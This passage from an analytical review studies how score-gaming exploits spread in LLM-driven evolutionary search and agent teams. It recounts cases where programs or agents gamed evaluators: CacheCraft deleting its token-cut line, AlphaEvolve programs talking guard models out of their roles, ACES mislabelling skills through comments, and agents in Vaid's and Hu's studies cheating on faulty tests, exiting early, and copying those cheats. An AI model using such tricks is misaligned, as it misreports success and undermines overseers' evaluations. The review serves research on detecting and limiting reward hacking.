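The escape result of Dang and colleagues depends on working very close to this threshold. In one of their settings, tournaments of three choose the parents and mutation flips an average of 1.098 bits per child. A misleading candidate that needs all its bits survives mutation a third of the time, so it leaves barely more than one intact copy on average. Candidates on the way to the true optimum survive mutation more often, because at least a quarter of all single-bit changes do them no harm. By the bound Dang and colleagues prove, more than 42 percent of these candidates' children are still on the way to the optimum. Each candidate averages more than one such child as long as misleading candidates make up less than about 11 percent of the population.

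With the same mutation rate and much stronger selection, the misleading candidates would hold a large share of the population and block the route. Selection strength decides the outcome in this case only because the exploit is more fragile than the honest solution. Weaker selection has no similar effect on the empty-list program, which is copied intact more often than any honest program.

### Eicher's simulations

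*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) directly varies the strength of selection on simulated AI models. Each model is a bundle of "beliefs", and each belief has an alignment signal, which is how well it does on a test, and a true value, which is its real effect on the world. The signal corresponds to the proxy score and the true value to the intended goal. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

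An earlier write-up by Eicher, *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, describes a population of 300 models that evolves for 100 generations. Each model holds 50 beliefs from a pool of 3,000, and each test question activates a random tenth of the pool. A model's score is the average signal of its activated beliefs. Boltzmann selection picks the parents, and its strength depends on β, an inverse temperature unrelated to the β of linear ranking. In the basic version, children are exact copies. Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

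| What Eicher varied | Range | Final share of deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Selection strength β | 1 to 15 | between 0.190 and 0.214 |
| Correlation between signal and true value | 0 to 1 | from 0.347 down to 0 |

The population became uniform almost at once at β = 15 and took much longer at low selection strengths. The final shares were nearly the same at every strength, but they changed with the correlation.

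Selection strength mattered so little because, without mutation, selection can only copy the 300 bundles a run starts with. The average signal of 50 random beliefs has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the best of 300 such averages should lie about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, or near 0.41. Eicher's final scores were between 0.39 and 0.43. The runs ended with copies of one of the best starting models, and stronger selection only made this happen sooner.

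When the correlation was below 0.6, stronger selection went with slightly lower true value, but Eicher found the effect too weak to see in the share of deceptive beliefs. The effect was slightly clearer in a version with mutation, where raising β from 1 to 15 lowered the mean true value from −0.058 to −0.083. At β = 15 the final score was 0.962 with mutation and 0.698 without it, so nearly all the extra selection pressure acted on the score.

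In a second version, Eicher draws beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster made up 10 percent of the pool, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 31.8 percent, only a few points above the starting share of roughly 27 to 30 percent. The starting share was well above 10 percent because many beliefs in the neutral cluster, and a few in the benign one, also combine a positive signal with a negative value, which is Eicher's definition of deceptive.

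Eicher also changed the test during a run. Gradually raising the correlation between signal and value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 points but also lowered scores. On its own, adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered the mean true value. Combining both measures with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points, raised the true value and left scores unchanged.

This toy model doesn't directly test the claim about loopholes. In most settings deceptive beliefs are common from the start (a quarter of all beliefs in the basic version when signal and value are uncorrelated, and a sixth at a correlation of 0.5), and their signals are no stronger than the positive signals of other beliefs. The model has no equivalent of a single program that suddenly outscores everyone. The beliefs also act independently of one another, and all the evaluators are alike. The simulations do show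 that selection strength can matter very little when the population contains no new variation, and that the link between score and goal matters a great deal.

### The breeder's relation

Animal and plant breeders have a formula for this link. They often select on a trait that they can measure in order to improve one that they can't. The expected gain in the goal from one round of selection is

change in mean goal = I × ρ × σ

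where I is the selection intensity, ρ is the correlation between score and goal, and σ is the standard deviation of the goal. Selection raises the mean score by I standard deviations. If score and goal follow a joint normal distribution, each standard deviation of score brings ρ standard deviations of goal, and multiplying by σ converts this into the goal's own units. (The formula assumes that offspring inherit both traits fully.) With tournaments of two, a correlation of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 5 points, the goal rises by 0.564 × 0.8 × 5, or about 2.3 points.

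The relation fits Eicher's runs well. Picking the best of 300 models gives a selection intensity of about 2.9, and the standard deviation is about 0.14. For a correlation of 0.5, the relation predicts a mean true value of 0.20, and the runs gave 0.174 to 0.227. For a correlation of 1, it predicts 0.41, and the runs gave 0.398.

It has also held up for a single inherited trait. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the classic version, in which the response equals the heritability times the selection differential (how far the selected parents' mean lies above the population's). *forqs* (2013), which describes a program for simulating genetic change, tested this for truncation selection on a trait controlled by ten genes of equal effect. The responses matched the equation at heritabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

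Ten genes of equal effect give a nearly normal distribution, but an exploit violates that condition. *An alternative to the breeder's and Lande's equations* (2013) names normality as a fundamental assumption of the breeder's equation. In the sorting example, suppose that the honest scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 5, and that each honest program's score equals its true sorting quality. The correlation between score and quality is then exactly 1. One empty-list program among 1,000, with a score of 100 and a quality of 0, lowers the correlation to 0.82. With 12 copies the correlation is about zero, and with more it is negative. An estimate made from honest programs before the exploit appeared would not reveal any of this.

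The next table shows the takeover under tournaments of two. All honest programs have a score and a quality of 70, as in the original example, to isolate the exploit's effect.

| Generation | Share of the exploit | Mean score | Mean goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 70.9 | 67.8 |
| 8 | 23% | 76.8 | 54.2 |
| 10 | 64% | 89.2 | 25.1 |
| 12 | 98% | 99.5 | 1.2 |

Among honest programs, each extra point of score came with an extra point of quality. Extrapolating from this would forecast a mean goal of 99.5 in generation 12, but the actual mean is 1.2. A smaller correlation ρ would also give a wrong forecast, because any positive value predicts a rise in the goal.

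The Price equation, a more general formula, still works. When copying is perfect, the change in the mean goal equals the covariance between a candidate's goal and its number of copies, whatever the distributions. In generation 8 an empty-list program leaves 1.77 copies on average and an honest program 0.77. The covariance is −12.2, so the mean goal falls by 12.2 points in one generation while the mean score rises by 5.2. However, the equation requires the true goal value of every candidate, and a user who had those values wouldn't need a proxy score.

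### When weaker selection helps

The best argument for weaker selection is that it gives honest lineages time to improve. The two-peak experiments in *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* partly support this, because populations lost one of the peaks more often under stronger selection. Whether the extra time lets honest programs outcompete an exploit depends on how they improve.

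Suppose the exploit scores 71, and one in 10,000 offspring of honest parents jumps to a higher score. The table gives the number of honest offspring born during a takeover in a population of 1,000, and the chance that at least one such jump occurs and its lineage survives. The last column is for honest programs that improve by many small steps instead. It is the selection intensity times the takeover time, assuming that mutation keeps the spread of honest scores constant.

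| Rule | Takeover time | Honest offspring | Chance of overtaking by a jump | Honest progress by small steps, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament of 7 | 4.5 | 2,750 | 24% | 6.1 |
| Tournament of 4 | 6.4 | 4,070 | 33% | 6.6 |
| Tournament of 2 | 12.8 | 8,630 | 50% | 7.2 |
| Linear ranking, β = 1.5 | 27.6 | 15,640 | 60% | 7.8 |

Weaker selection clearly helps if honest progress comes in rare jumps, because a longer takeover allows more attempts, and this outweighs the greater risk of losing a good new program by chance. If progress comes in small steps, weaker selection helps little. It slows the honest programs by nearly the same factor as the exploit, so they improve by almost the same amount before they die out. Under all four rules, the honest programs overtake an exploit that starts two standard deviations ahead of their average, but not one that starts 15 ahead.

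None of this helps against an exploit with the maximum score, because honest programs can at best tie it, as the perfect sorting program did.

Weakening selection too far can stall the search for legitimate solutions while a compact exploit still spreads. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* reviews a proof that non-elitist algorithms can stall under weak selection on any bit-string problem with a modest number of optima.

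Goldberg and Deb also listed the opposite strategy, which is to use a high growth ratio, seize the best material quickly, and let mutation restore what is missing. They thought this works when simple mutation can restore the missing material in reasonable time. Mutation cannot do this after the empty-list program takes over, because selection works against every partial repair.

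## Exploits that took over in recorded runs

Timing a takeover in a real run requires counting the candidates that carry the exploit in every generation, but published accounts rarely include that count. Most describe the exploit and give its score, and some also say which program led the run and when. The two most detailed records come from a search for memory-saving code, where researchers noted a change of leader, and a simulated market, where researchers traced every agent back to its founder.

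### A memory-saving program that saved nothing

While a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache. For long prompts, this cache can take up more memory than the model itself. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes CacheCraft, a system that evolves rules for discarding most of the cache. Each candidate is a short Python module that rates the tokens and returns the positions of the ones to keep. In the longest run, a rule had to keep 17 percent of the tokens. The evaluator had a model answer test questions using only the remaining cache, and scored the answers from 0 to 100. The designers wanted good answers from little memory, but the score depended only on the answers.

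That run used OpenEvolve with 12 islands and 1,500 iterations, each of which produced one new program. Every island kept its programs in a MAP-Elites archive, a grid whose cells hold one program each. The grid's axes are the length of the code and how much it differs from other programs. A new program enters its cell if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring program. The algorithm chose parents using a softmax over a mix of 70 percent score and 30 percent recency. At intervals, the islands passed copies of their best programs around a ring.

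In such an archive, an exact copy of the leader is assigned to the leader's cell and cannot replace it, because their scores are equal. A lineage therefore spreads within an island only by producing variants that belong in other cells. The recency term also gives every new program a temporary advantage, whether it is an exploit or a legitimate solution.

At iteration 1073 the best program in the run was honest and scored 90.7. It rated tokens by the same three signals as the researchers' best rule, which scored 91.2 and came from a separate run with a much better starting program. At iteration 1264 a program from an unrelated island took the lead with 95.6, the same score as a model that keeps its whole cache. Five characters had disappeared from its last step. The original line reads

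`np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

The first part rearranges the token positions so that the k best come last, and `[-k:]` selects those k. Without `[-k:]`, the function returns every position, so the program discards nothing.

The model should not have been able to edit that line. Comments in the code marked the part it was allowed to change, but OpenEvolve's default prompt did not mention the markers, and its editing tool accepted changes outside them.

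Descendants probably inherit this exploit very reliably. Once a program keeps every token, the ratings no longer matter, so almost any change to the rating code leaves the score at about 95.6. Descendants can therefore vary in length and wording, which they must do to occupy more cells.

The exploit took the lead at once but had little time to spread. Only about 12 percent of the model's proposals passed the evaluator's checks and entered the archive, or about 180 programs over the whole run and about 28 after iteration 1264. At that rate, the exploit's descendants were a minority of the archive when the run ended. The true number of descendants may be higher, since migration adds copies and the exploit's offspring may have passed the checks more often than the average proposal.

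The researchers tracked the best program, not the number of programs without the cut, so nobody can check this estimate against their figures. They did measure how much weight each of 621 archived programs from 13 runs gave to the three favoured signals, and in every run the average weight was higher in the last generation than in the first. Counting the programs without the cut in the same archives would have shown how far the exploit spread.

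Another reason for caution is that the displacement happened in the only long run that finished. The researchers launched two others, but both stalled before saving anything. The description of the finished run is also inconsistent. According to one appendix, its evaluator checked whether each program kept exactly the permitted number of tokens, but a working check of that kind would have rejected the winner.

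The trick had already won two of four earlier runs. The four runs lasted 500 iterations each and differed in the number of islands and the temperature of the language model. Both winning programs scored 95.6, suspiciously close to the 95.7 of a model with its full cache. When the researchers put the missing cut back and retested both programs with 12 percent of the tokens kept, one scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the researchers' best rule. The best programs from the two runs without the trick scored 28.9 and 20.6.

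So one exploit concealed a fairly good rating rule and the other a poor one, but selection could not favor either while both scored 95.6.

### Lineages in a simulated market

Unlike the cache study, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) recorded lines of descent. Its 20 agents all ran the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before its task). In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, the difference between two products of five-digit numbers.

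Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers were free but each token of output cost one unit. Agents with a negative balance went bankrupt and left the population. To replace each one, the program picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had the model rewrite that parent's prompt "with variation". In a third condition, without selection, the program removed two random agents each round and picked parents at random from the whole population. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

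| | Wrong answers fined | Tokens charged | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Output tokens per answer | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founders with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Leading founder's share of final agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed when the market charged for tokens, even though it neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy directly. Agents that wrote out their working got more answers right but were charged for more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. By the end, the prompts in this market contained phrases like "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

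The condition without selection is a good control for the lineages because it replaced as many agents per round as the token market. The leading founder's descendants made up 32 percent of the final population by chance alone and 93 percent with selection. Every final agent descended from one founder in eight of the ten token-market runs, and in none of the runs without selection.

A rough calculation suggests about this speed. Suppose one founder's descendants are always the most profitable agents. Starting with one of the five breeding places, they need about ten replacements on average (5/1 + 5/2 + 5/3 + 5/4) to fill all five, then 15 more to fill the population. The token market had about 50 replacements per run, or two and a half generations, so there was time for a complete takeover even with some setbacks.

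The payment rules probably explain why no lineage dominated to the same degree when wrong answers were fined. An agent in that market breaks even if it gets 80 percent of its answers right. At 94 percent it earns 70 units a round on average and rarely goes bankrupt, so few places become free and several lineages survive. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. The average agent there was still losing 60 units a round at the end, and the bankruptcies continued.

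Pilgrim and colleagues write that the result "looks somewhat like reward hacking" but hesitate to call it that. They specified no reward function, and the agents never learned the payment rule or received any feedback. Accuracy fell because selection on one trait also changed a correlated trait, not because an individual agent exploited a badly written rule.

A loophole, as defined here, does not require an agent to know about it. The empty-list program, for example, has no information about how its evaluator works. In this market, selection acted on profit, which stood for the value of the arithmetic service described in the original prompt. If the service's customers want correct answers, a payment of 100 units for any answer is a loophole, and a prompt that suppresses the working is an exploit. A stronger objection is that the intended goal is an assumption, because the market had no customers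 and nobody had stated a goal for it.

The 93 percent figure is the share descended from one founder, not the share of prompts that use the exploit. All founders had slightly different versions of the same prompt, and the winning lineage may have acquired its terse instructions only through later rewrites. The fall in accuracy to 10 percent is better evidence that the behaviour itself had spread. Without selection, the rewritten prompts drifted towards longer and more accurate answers, so selection also had to overcome the model's own tendency, though ten runs were too few for that drift to be statistically significant. The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the researchers calibrated some settings in a pilot.

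### Exploits in archives built for variety

Most other records are anecdotes. The classic source is Lehman and colleagues' collection, which first appeared in 2018 and in a journal in 2020. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel with 26 accounts from across machine learning, 16 of them new and told by the scientists involved. Researchers contribute such stories because the outcome surprised them, so the collections can't show how often a search ends in an exploit, and they probably leave out cases where an exploit appeared and died out. A few of the stories do include some detail about how an exploit spread.

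One exploit from the older collection involved self-copying programs. Wilke and colleagues wanted to prevent their population from evolving faster replication, so they tested each mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway. The successful programs stopped replicating whenever they received the test environment's inputs and copied themselves quickly outside it. The test could not detect this, but the researchers noticed because they also measured replication in the population itself.

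Two cases in the newer collection involve MAP-Elites archives like those in CacheCraft. Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe responses, so that developers can find its weaknesses. Its first version used a classifier to score each prompt by the probability that the response was unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the mutations produced text so unusual that the classifier also failed and labelled safe responses as unsafe. The search favoured them, and the archive filled up with prompts that did not work. The team replaced the score with a judge that compares responses, which was harder to fool.

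The other system, ACES, generates programming puzzles. Its archive had a cell for every combination of ten skills, such as recursion or string manipulation. One language model wrote each puzzle. A second decided which skills it required, and this determined the puzzle's cell. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the first model began to put comments at the top of its code that listed a complex set of skills as required. The second model assigned those skills to the puzzle even when the code below was a simple, unrelated script. These puzzles filled most of the cells.

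The grid of cells, which is meant to stop one kind of candidate from crowding out the rest, helped the exploit here. The loophole was in the labels that assigned puzzles to cells, so a mislabelled puzzle could take an empty cell without outscoring any correctly labelled one. The grid also looked varied when its contents were not. Pourcel and colleagues, who built ACES, closed the loophole by removing comments from the code before passing it to the second model.

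Neither account gives the archive's contents over time, so "filled" is the most precise available description of the spread.

### Exploits that improved by small steps

The empty-list program has the top score from the start, while other exploits begin with a small advantage and improve, with each version displacing the one before.

In a 2002 experiment retold by Dharna and colleagues, Bird and Layzell tried to evolve electronic circuits that produced a steady 25-kilohertz wave. They removed the capacitors that a normal design needs and, to help the search start, rewarded any measurable signal, even noise. The best circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit worked as a radio, using the tracks of its circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The evaluator sampled the output for only two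 milliseconds, during which those signals looked stable. Because the reward for noise gave weak amplifiers a score above zero, selection could improve them long before they resembled an oscillator.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which describes AlphaEvolve's work on 67 problems, contains a better-documented sequence. The mathematicians invented a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors, which had prizes of $0, $100 and $110 behind them. An evolved program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

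Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that always wins 110 dollars if the guards follow the rules. It averaged only 83 because the cheap models playing the guards misunderstood its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to 93 and then 94. Later programs no longer relied on the puzzle's logic and instead used their questions to persuade the models to drop their roles as guards. Scores rose to 96, 98, 103 and finally 110.

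The evaluator undervalued the honest solution here, scoring a perfect strategy at 83 instead of 110. The honest rewordings the mathematicians list scored at most 94, so the best remaining way to improve was to manipulate the guards. The same team saw something similar in a game where programs had to identify hidden mathematical functions and could pay to question a cheap model that knew the answer. The best programs came to specialise in getting the model to reveal the function. The team fixed this by restricting the model to yes or no answers, although it still answered many questions wrongly. Scoring one program took hundreds of calls to the model, so the team could afford only a very cheap one.

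The list of scores shows which exploit led but not how many programs used it. Goldberg and Deb's warning about overlapping takeovers also applies to an exploit that improves in this way.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* mentions a third type of loophole, in which a condition should hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, but the evaluator checks it at only finitely many points. A candidate can then pass the check and violate the condition between those points. MadEvolve's cosmology algorithms exploited a similar difference between a measure and what it was meant to represent.

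### Counts of exploits in program search

Bäuerle and colleagues followed eleven mathematicians, who often discovered exploits only after a period of apparent success. One said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The mathematicians mostly tracked the best score, which does not show what share of the population uses an exploit.

These experiments probably hold the best unused evidence on takeovers. Bäuerle and colleagues logged the tree of candidates for each experiment, which should make it possible to trace an exploit's descendants, but they published no counts of them. Users also tended to stop a short exploratory experiment and restart with a modified version, so many takeovers in these logs are likely to be incomplete. The anecdotes have the opposite bias, because they favour runs where the exploit took over the whole population.

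Oved and colleagues, who audited the results of several search methods on five tasks, give the clearest figure for how much of a population an exploit took over. In their worst transaction-scheduling run, over a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. In three runs on that task, the upper part of the archive contained only the exploit, so the researchers excluded those runs. Auditing mattered less on CloudCast, the data-transfer task, where removing an exploit lowered one method's result from 1.08 to 1.05. That exploit gave the simulator false information about the network, which made the calculated cost a fraction of the true one. Rerunning the program produces the same false cost, so only a comparison with the real network reveals the error.

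*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* describes another loophole in the same task. A CloudCast program searched the running software for the evaluator's functions, used them to test several plans, and returned the plan with the highest score. The researchers found the exploit by reading the code. Their score cut-off works only while exploits score visibly higher than honest programs.

A final share of one third is hard to compare with the settled shares in the theory. The exploit may still have been spreading, or the language model's broken and unrelated proposals may already have been limiting its share. Measuring the share at several points during the run would show which was happening.

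*SpecBench* tracks reward hacking over time. One coding agent, OpenCode, had the largest typical gap between apparent and real performance for most of the run. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps that grew at later steps. These gaps measure how severe the hacking was, not how many candidates shared a particular exploit. The warning in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* rests on argument rather than measurement.

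None of these studies measures how long the same exploit takes to spread under different tournament sizes. Eicher's simulations varied the strength of selection but contained no single exploit to time. The takeover formulas agree well with simulations on artificial scores, and the simulated market is roughly consistent with them. Whether they predict the speed of a takeover when a language model writes the mutations is still an open question. A fairly simple experiment could use an evaluator with a known loophole, such as CacheCraft's without its length check, plant one copy of the exploit in an honest population, and count its descendants under tournaments of two and of seven.

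## Spread by imitation instead of inheritance

An exploit can also spread by imitation, when a candidate or agent copies it from a program that is not its ancestor. A count of the exploit's descendants misses these cases. Random mutation can't imitate, because it doesn't use information from other candidates. A language model can read another program, work out how it got its score, and write the same trick into the program it is editing.

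### Examples in the prompt

An AlphaEvolve prompt includes the parent program and several others, which Novikov and colleagues call inspirations. Their sample prompt describes the inspirations as programs that "performed well on the task at hand" and lists each program's scores above its code. A high-scoring exploit would be described the same way as a real improvement.

Only the parent counts as an ancestor, although the model also reads other programs, called inspirations. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system that works this way. Merging code from two programs directly tends to produce errors, so the model reads several inspirations and works their ideas into the parent. When the system refines good programs, it draws inspirations with odds inversely proportional to their rank, so the top program in a population of 100 has about a 19 percent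 chance in each draw. The prompt also includes some of the parent's own ancestors, so an exploit that one edit removed can return from a grandparent.

Family trees can also be misleading, because CodeEvolve records a program that migrates between islands as the root of a new tree. A user who counts roots would mistake a migrated exploit for an independent discovery.

Systems differ in whether they show the model examples from other islands. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that draws the parent and the inspirations from the same island. In *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026), the prompts for an island that has stopped improving include another island's top programs as "donor context". An exploit could spread between islands this way without any program migrating.

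### How imitation changes an exploit's growth

Under inheritance alone, selection sets the growth of a rare exploit, which multiplies by s × p per generation (tournament size times copy fidelity). Imitation adds a term that depends on who sees the exploit and how readily they copy it. Suppose each prompt shows k examples drawn at random from the population, and a model that sees the exploit adds it to an honest parent's child with probability c. A rare exploit then appears in about k prompts per generation for each copy that exists, so its growth ratio is

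s × p + k × c

With tournaments of two and a copy fidelity of 0.4, inheritance alone gives the exploit a growth ratio of 0.8 per generation, so it dies out. Showing two examples per prompt, each with a 15 percent chance of being copied, adds 0.3. This raises the ratio to 1.1, so the exploit can spread.

Prompts that show the best programs speed this up much more. If the three top programs in each OpenEvolve prompt are the highest scorers, a new leader appears in every prompt on its island, whichever program is the parent. In the sorting example, suppose that every prompt shows the empty-list program and that 10 percent of honest parents' children adopt its trick. With tournaments of two and perfect copying, about 100 of the 1,000 programs carry the exploit after one generation, compared with nearly seven generations by inheritance alone. The honest share falls to about one in a thousand after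 six generations, compared with 13 by inheritance alone.

The 10 percent figure is invented, and none of these papers measures the real one. A user could estimate it by logging the contents of every prompt and looking at children that carry the exploit although their parent did not. If such children are more common when the prompt showed the exploit than when it didn't, the difference is due to imitation and the rest is rediscovery.

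### Teams with a shared record

The best measurements of copying come from teams of AI agents, language models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Every agent received a programming problem with one wrong answer in its test file, so a correct program always failed a test. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for specific test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

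Team members could open a file with the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The system labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams, 94 percent of those who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

That gap probably overstates the effect of copying. The cheats in those teams came from live teammates on the same problem, and if one agent cheats on a problem, others are probably more likely to cheat on it even without copying. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated, for three OpenAI models.

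| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, but gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, often cheated without an example. Vaid traced this mainly to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 single agents that read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not see the sentence. In the live teams, a third of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. In most of the other experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so they measure how a cheat spreads and provide little evidence of how often one arises.

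The agents copied the idea more than the code. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own version.

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never copied a cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Copying a rejected exploit

An exploit that the evaluator rejects cannot spread by inheritance because it never becomes a parent, but others can still imitate it if they can see the code. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated.

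The label still affected copying. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, the share of agents copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid favours the explanation that acceptance works as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. Measurements inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, weakly support this. On a scale where 1 corresponds to being told that cheating is allowed, agents scored 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after an unlabelled one, with overlapping confidence intervals.

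The cheat also gave agents a method. No honest program could pass, and a teammate's code showed one way to do it. This explains why many agents copied rejected cheats, which permission alone does not explain.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On one programming problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

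The planted cheater can't account for most of the initial 11 percent, because it had only six neighbours, about 3 percent of the 191 unplanted agents. Vaid found a likely second cause in a separate experiment, where 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail and none cheated when the record was empty. So some of the apparent contagion may be agents reacting independently to the same failing test.

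The result also depended heavily on the problem. On a second one, none of 3,055 agents cheated, despite the same kind of planted cheater.

Cheating spread more slowly when the planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, reaching 12 percent after three rounds instead of 30 percent. In smaller teams, a chat warning worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82 percent if it showed the cheat as accepted.

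### Code, memory and plans

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, using a test program with known loopholes. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B learned to submit an extra configuration file that made failing tests count as passed, and Gemma-3-12B learned to end the test process early with a success code. Hu and colleagues then let 14 target models that had not had this training work alongside these models. They counted a submission as an exploit only if it contained a known trick, passed the leaky tests and failed a stricter evaluator.

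The exploits spread by three routes. In the simplest, the target saw the source's passing programs for other tasks. In the second, the two agents shared a memory. In each of 12 rounds, both solved the same new task and recorded their code and test results for later rounds. In the third, the source wrote a plan and the target wrote the code. The table shows how often selected targets used an exploit when Qwen was the source.

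| Target model | Ten example programs | Shared memory | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 29% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 14% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 16% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 11% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% | not tested |

(The last column gives the share of problems with at least one exploit, when the planner and the coder could both revise their work. The others give the share of submissions.)

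With a clean planner, the rates were 1 percent or lower. Llama-3.3-70B ignored the exploit in code but often carried it out when a plan proposed it, so a model's resistance to one route does not reliably predict its resistance to others. Copying also depended on the form of the exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the early exit in only 19 percent of submissions after ten examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file looks like an ordinary part of the test setup, while a bare exit command has no obvious connection to the task.

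### When copying sustains itself

Hu and colleagues also tested whether an exploit persists after its source has left. They built chains of six coders running the same model, each of which saw only passing programs from the coder before it. Suppose a small fraction x of those programs are exploits and each coder sees k of them. The chance of seeing one exploit is about kx, and the coder then copies it with probability θ. If the coder's other submissions pass with probability u, the next coder's exploit fraction is about R times x, where

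R = k × θ / u

The exploit spreads from a small start if R is above 1, much as an inherited exploit spreads if s × p is above 1. A coder that sees five examples and passes 80 percent of its tasks honestly must copy more than 16 percent of the time to sustain the exploit. With the same five examples and only 20 percent of tasks passed honestly, just over 4 percent is enough, because fewer honest programs dilute the exploit.

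On tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved at most half the time, the estimated R was 3.4 (confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the exploit came with comments that justified it, and below 1 without such comments. Exploits became more common along these chains, and their justifications became more frequent and persuasive. By the sixth coder, the early exit was often embedded in normal-looking code. After ten examples, Qwen3-235B copied this version in 87 percent of submissions, compared with 16 percent for the original.

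Hu and colleagues tested the formula by mixing correct programs into the candidates for sharing. The formula predicted that exploits would stop spreading when the added programs made up about 53 percent of the candidates. In the test, exploits spread when no programs were added, persisted at 36 percent, and declined at 53 and 69 percent.

### Why the two rankings of models disagree

In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied readily and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more often than GPT-5.5. The two studies had no target model in common, and Claude Opus 5 already copied the configuration file much less than Opus 4.7, so part of the difference between the studies may come from changes between Claude versions.

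The tasks also differed. Vaid's instructions forbade the exploit, while the target prompt in the simplest experiment of Hu and colleagues did not mention cheating. A model that strictly follows stated rules could therefore look safe in Vaid's study but not in the other. Vaid's agents could also run the tests repeatedly before submitting. GPT-5.5 became less resistant in a comparable setting. After it had seen ten examples from the Qwen source, Hu and colleagues returned its test failures and let it try again, and it used an exploit in 25 percent of the tasks it had first failed.

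A model may also copy a trick rarely because it cannot carry it out. Vaid considers this unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, since it identified and reported the faulty test each time.

### Copying without breeding

Vaid's agents and the target models of Hu and colleagues had fixed weights, and nobody bred new agents from the successful ones. The chains filtered by score, because only passing programs reached the next coder, but a higher score did not lead to more offspring. These studies therefore measure how readily models copy an exploit, but they don't give a takeover time under selection.

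Their copying rates may not carry over to evolutionary search either. Prompts in evolutionary search show the model programs for the same task, along with scores to beat, which could make copying more likely. The prompts may also describe the intended goal in a way that discourages copying.

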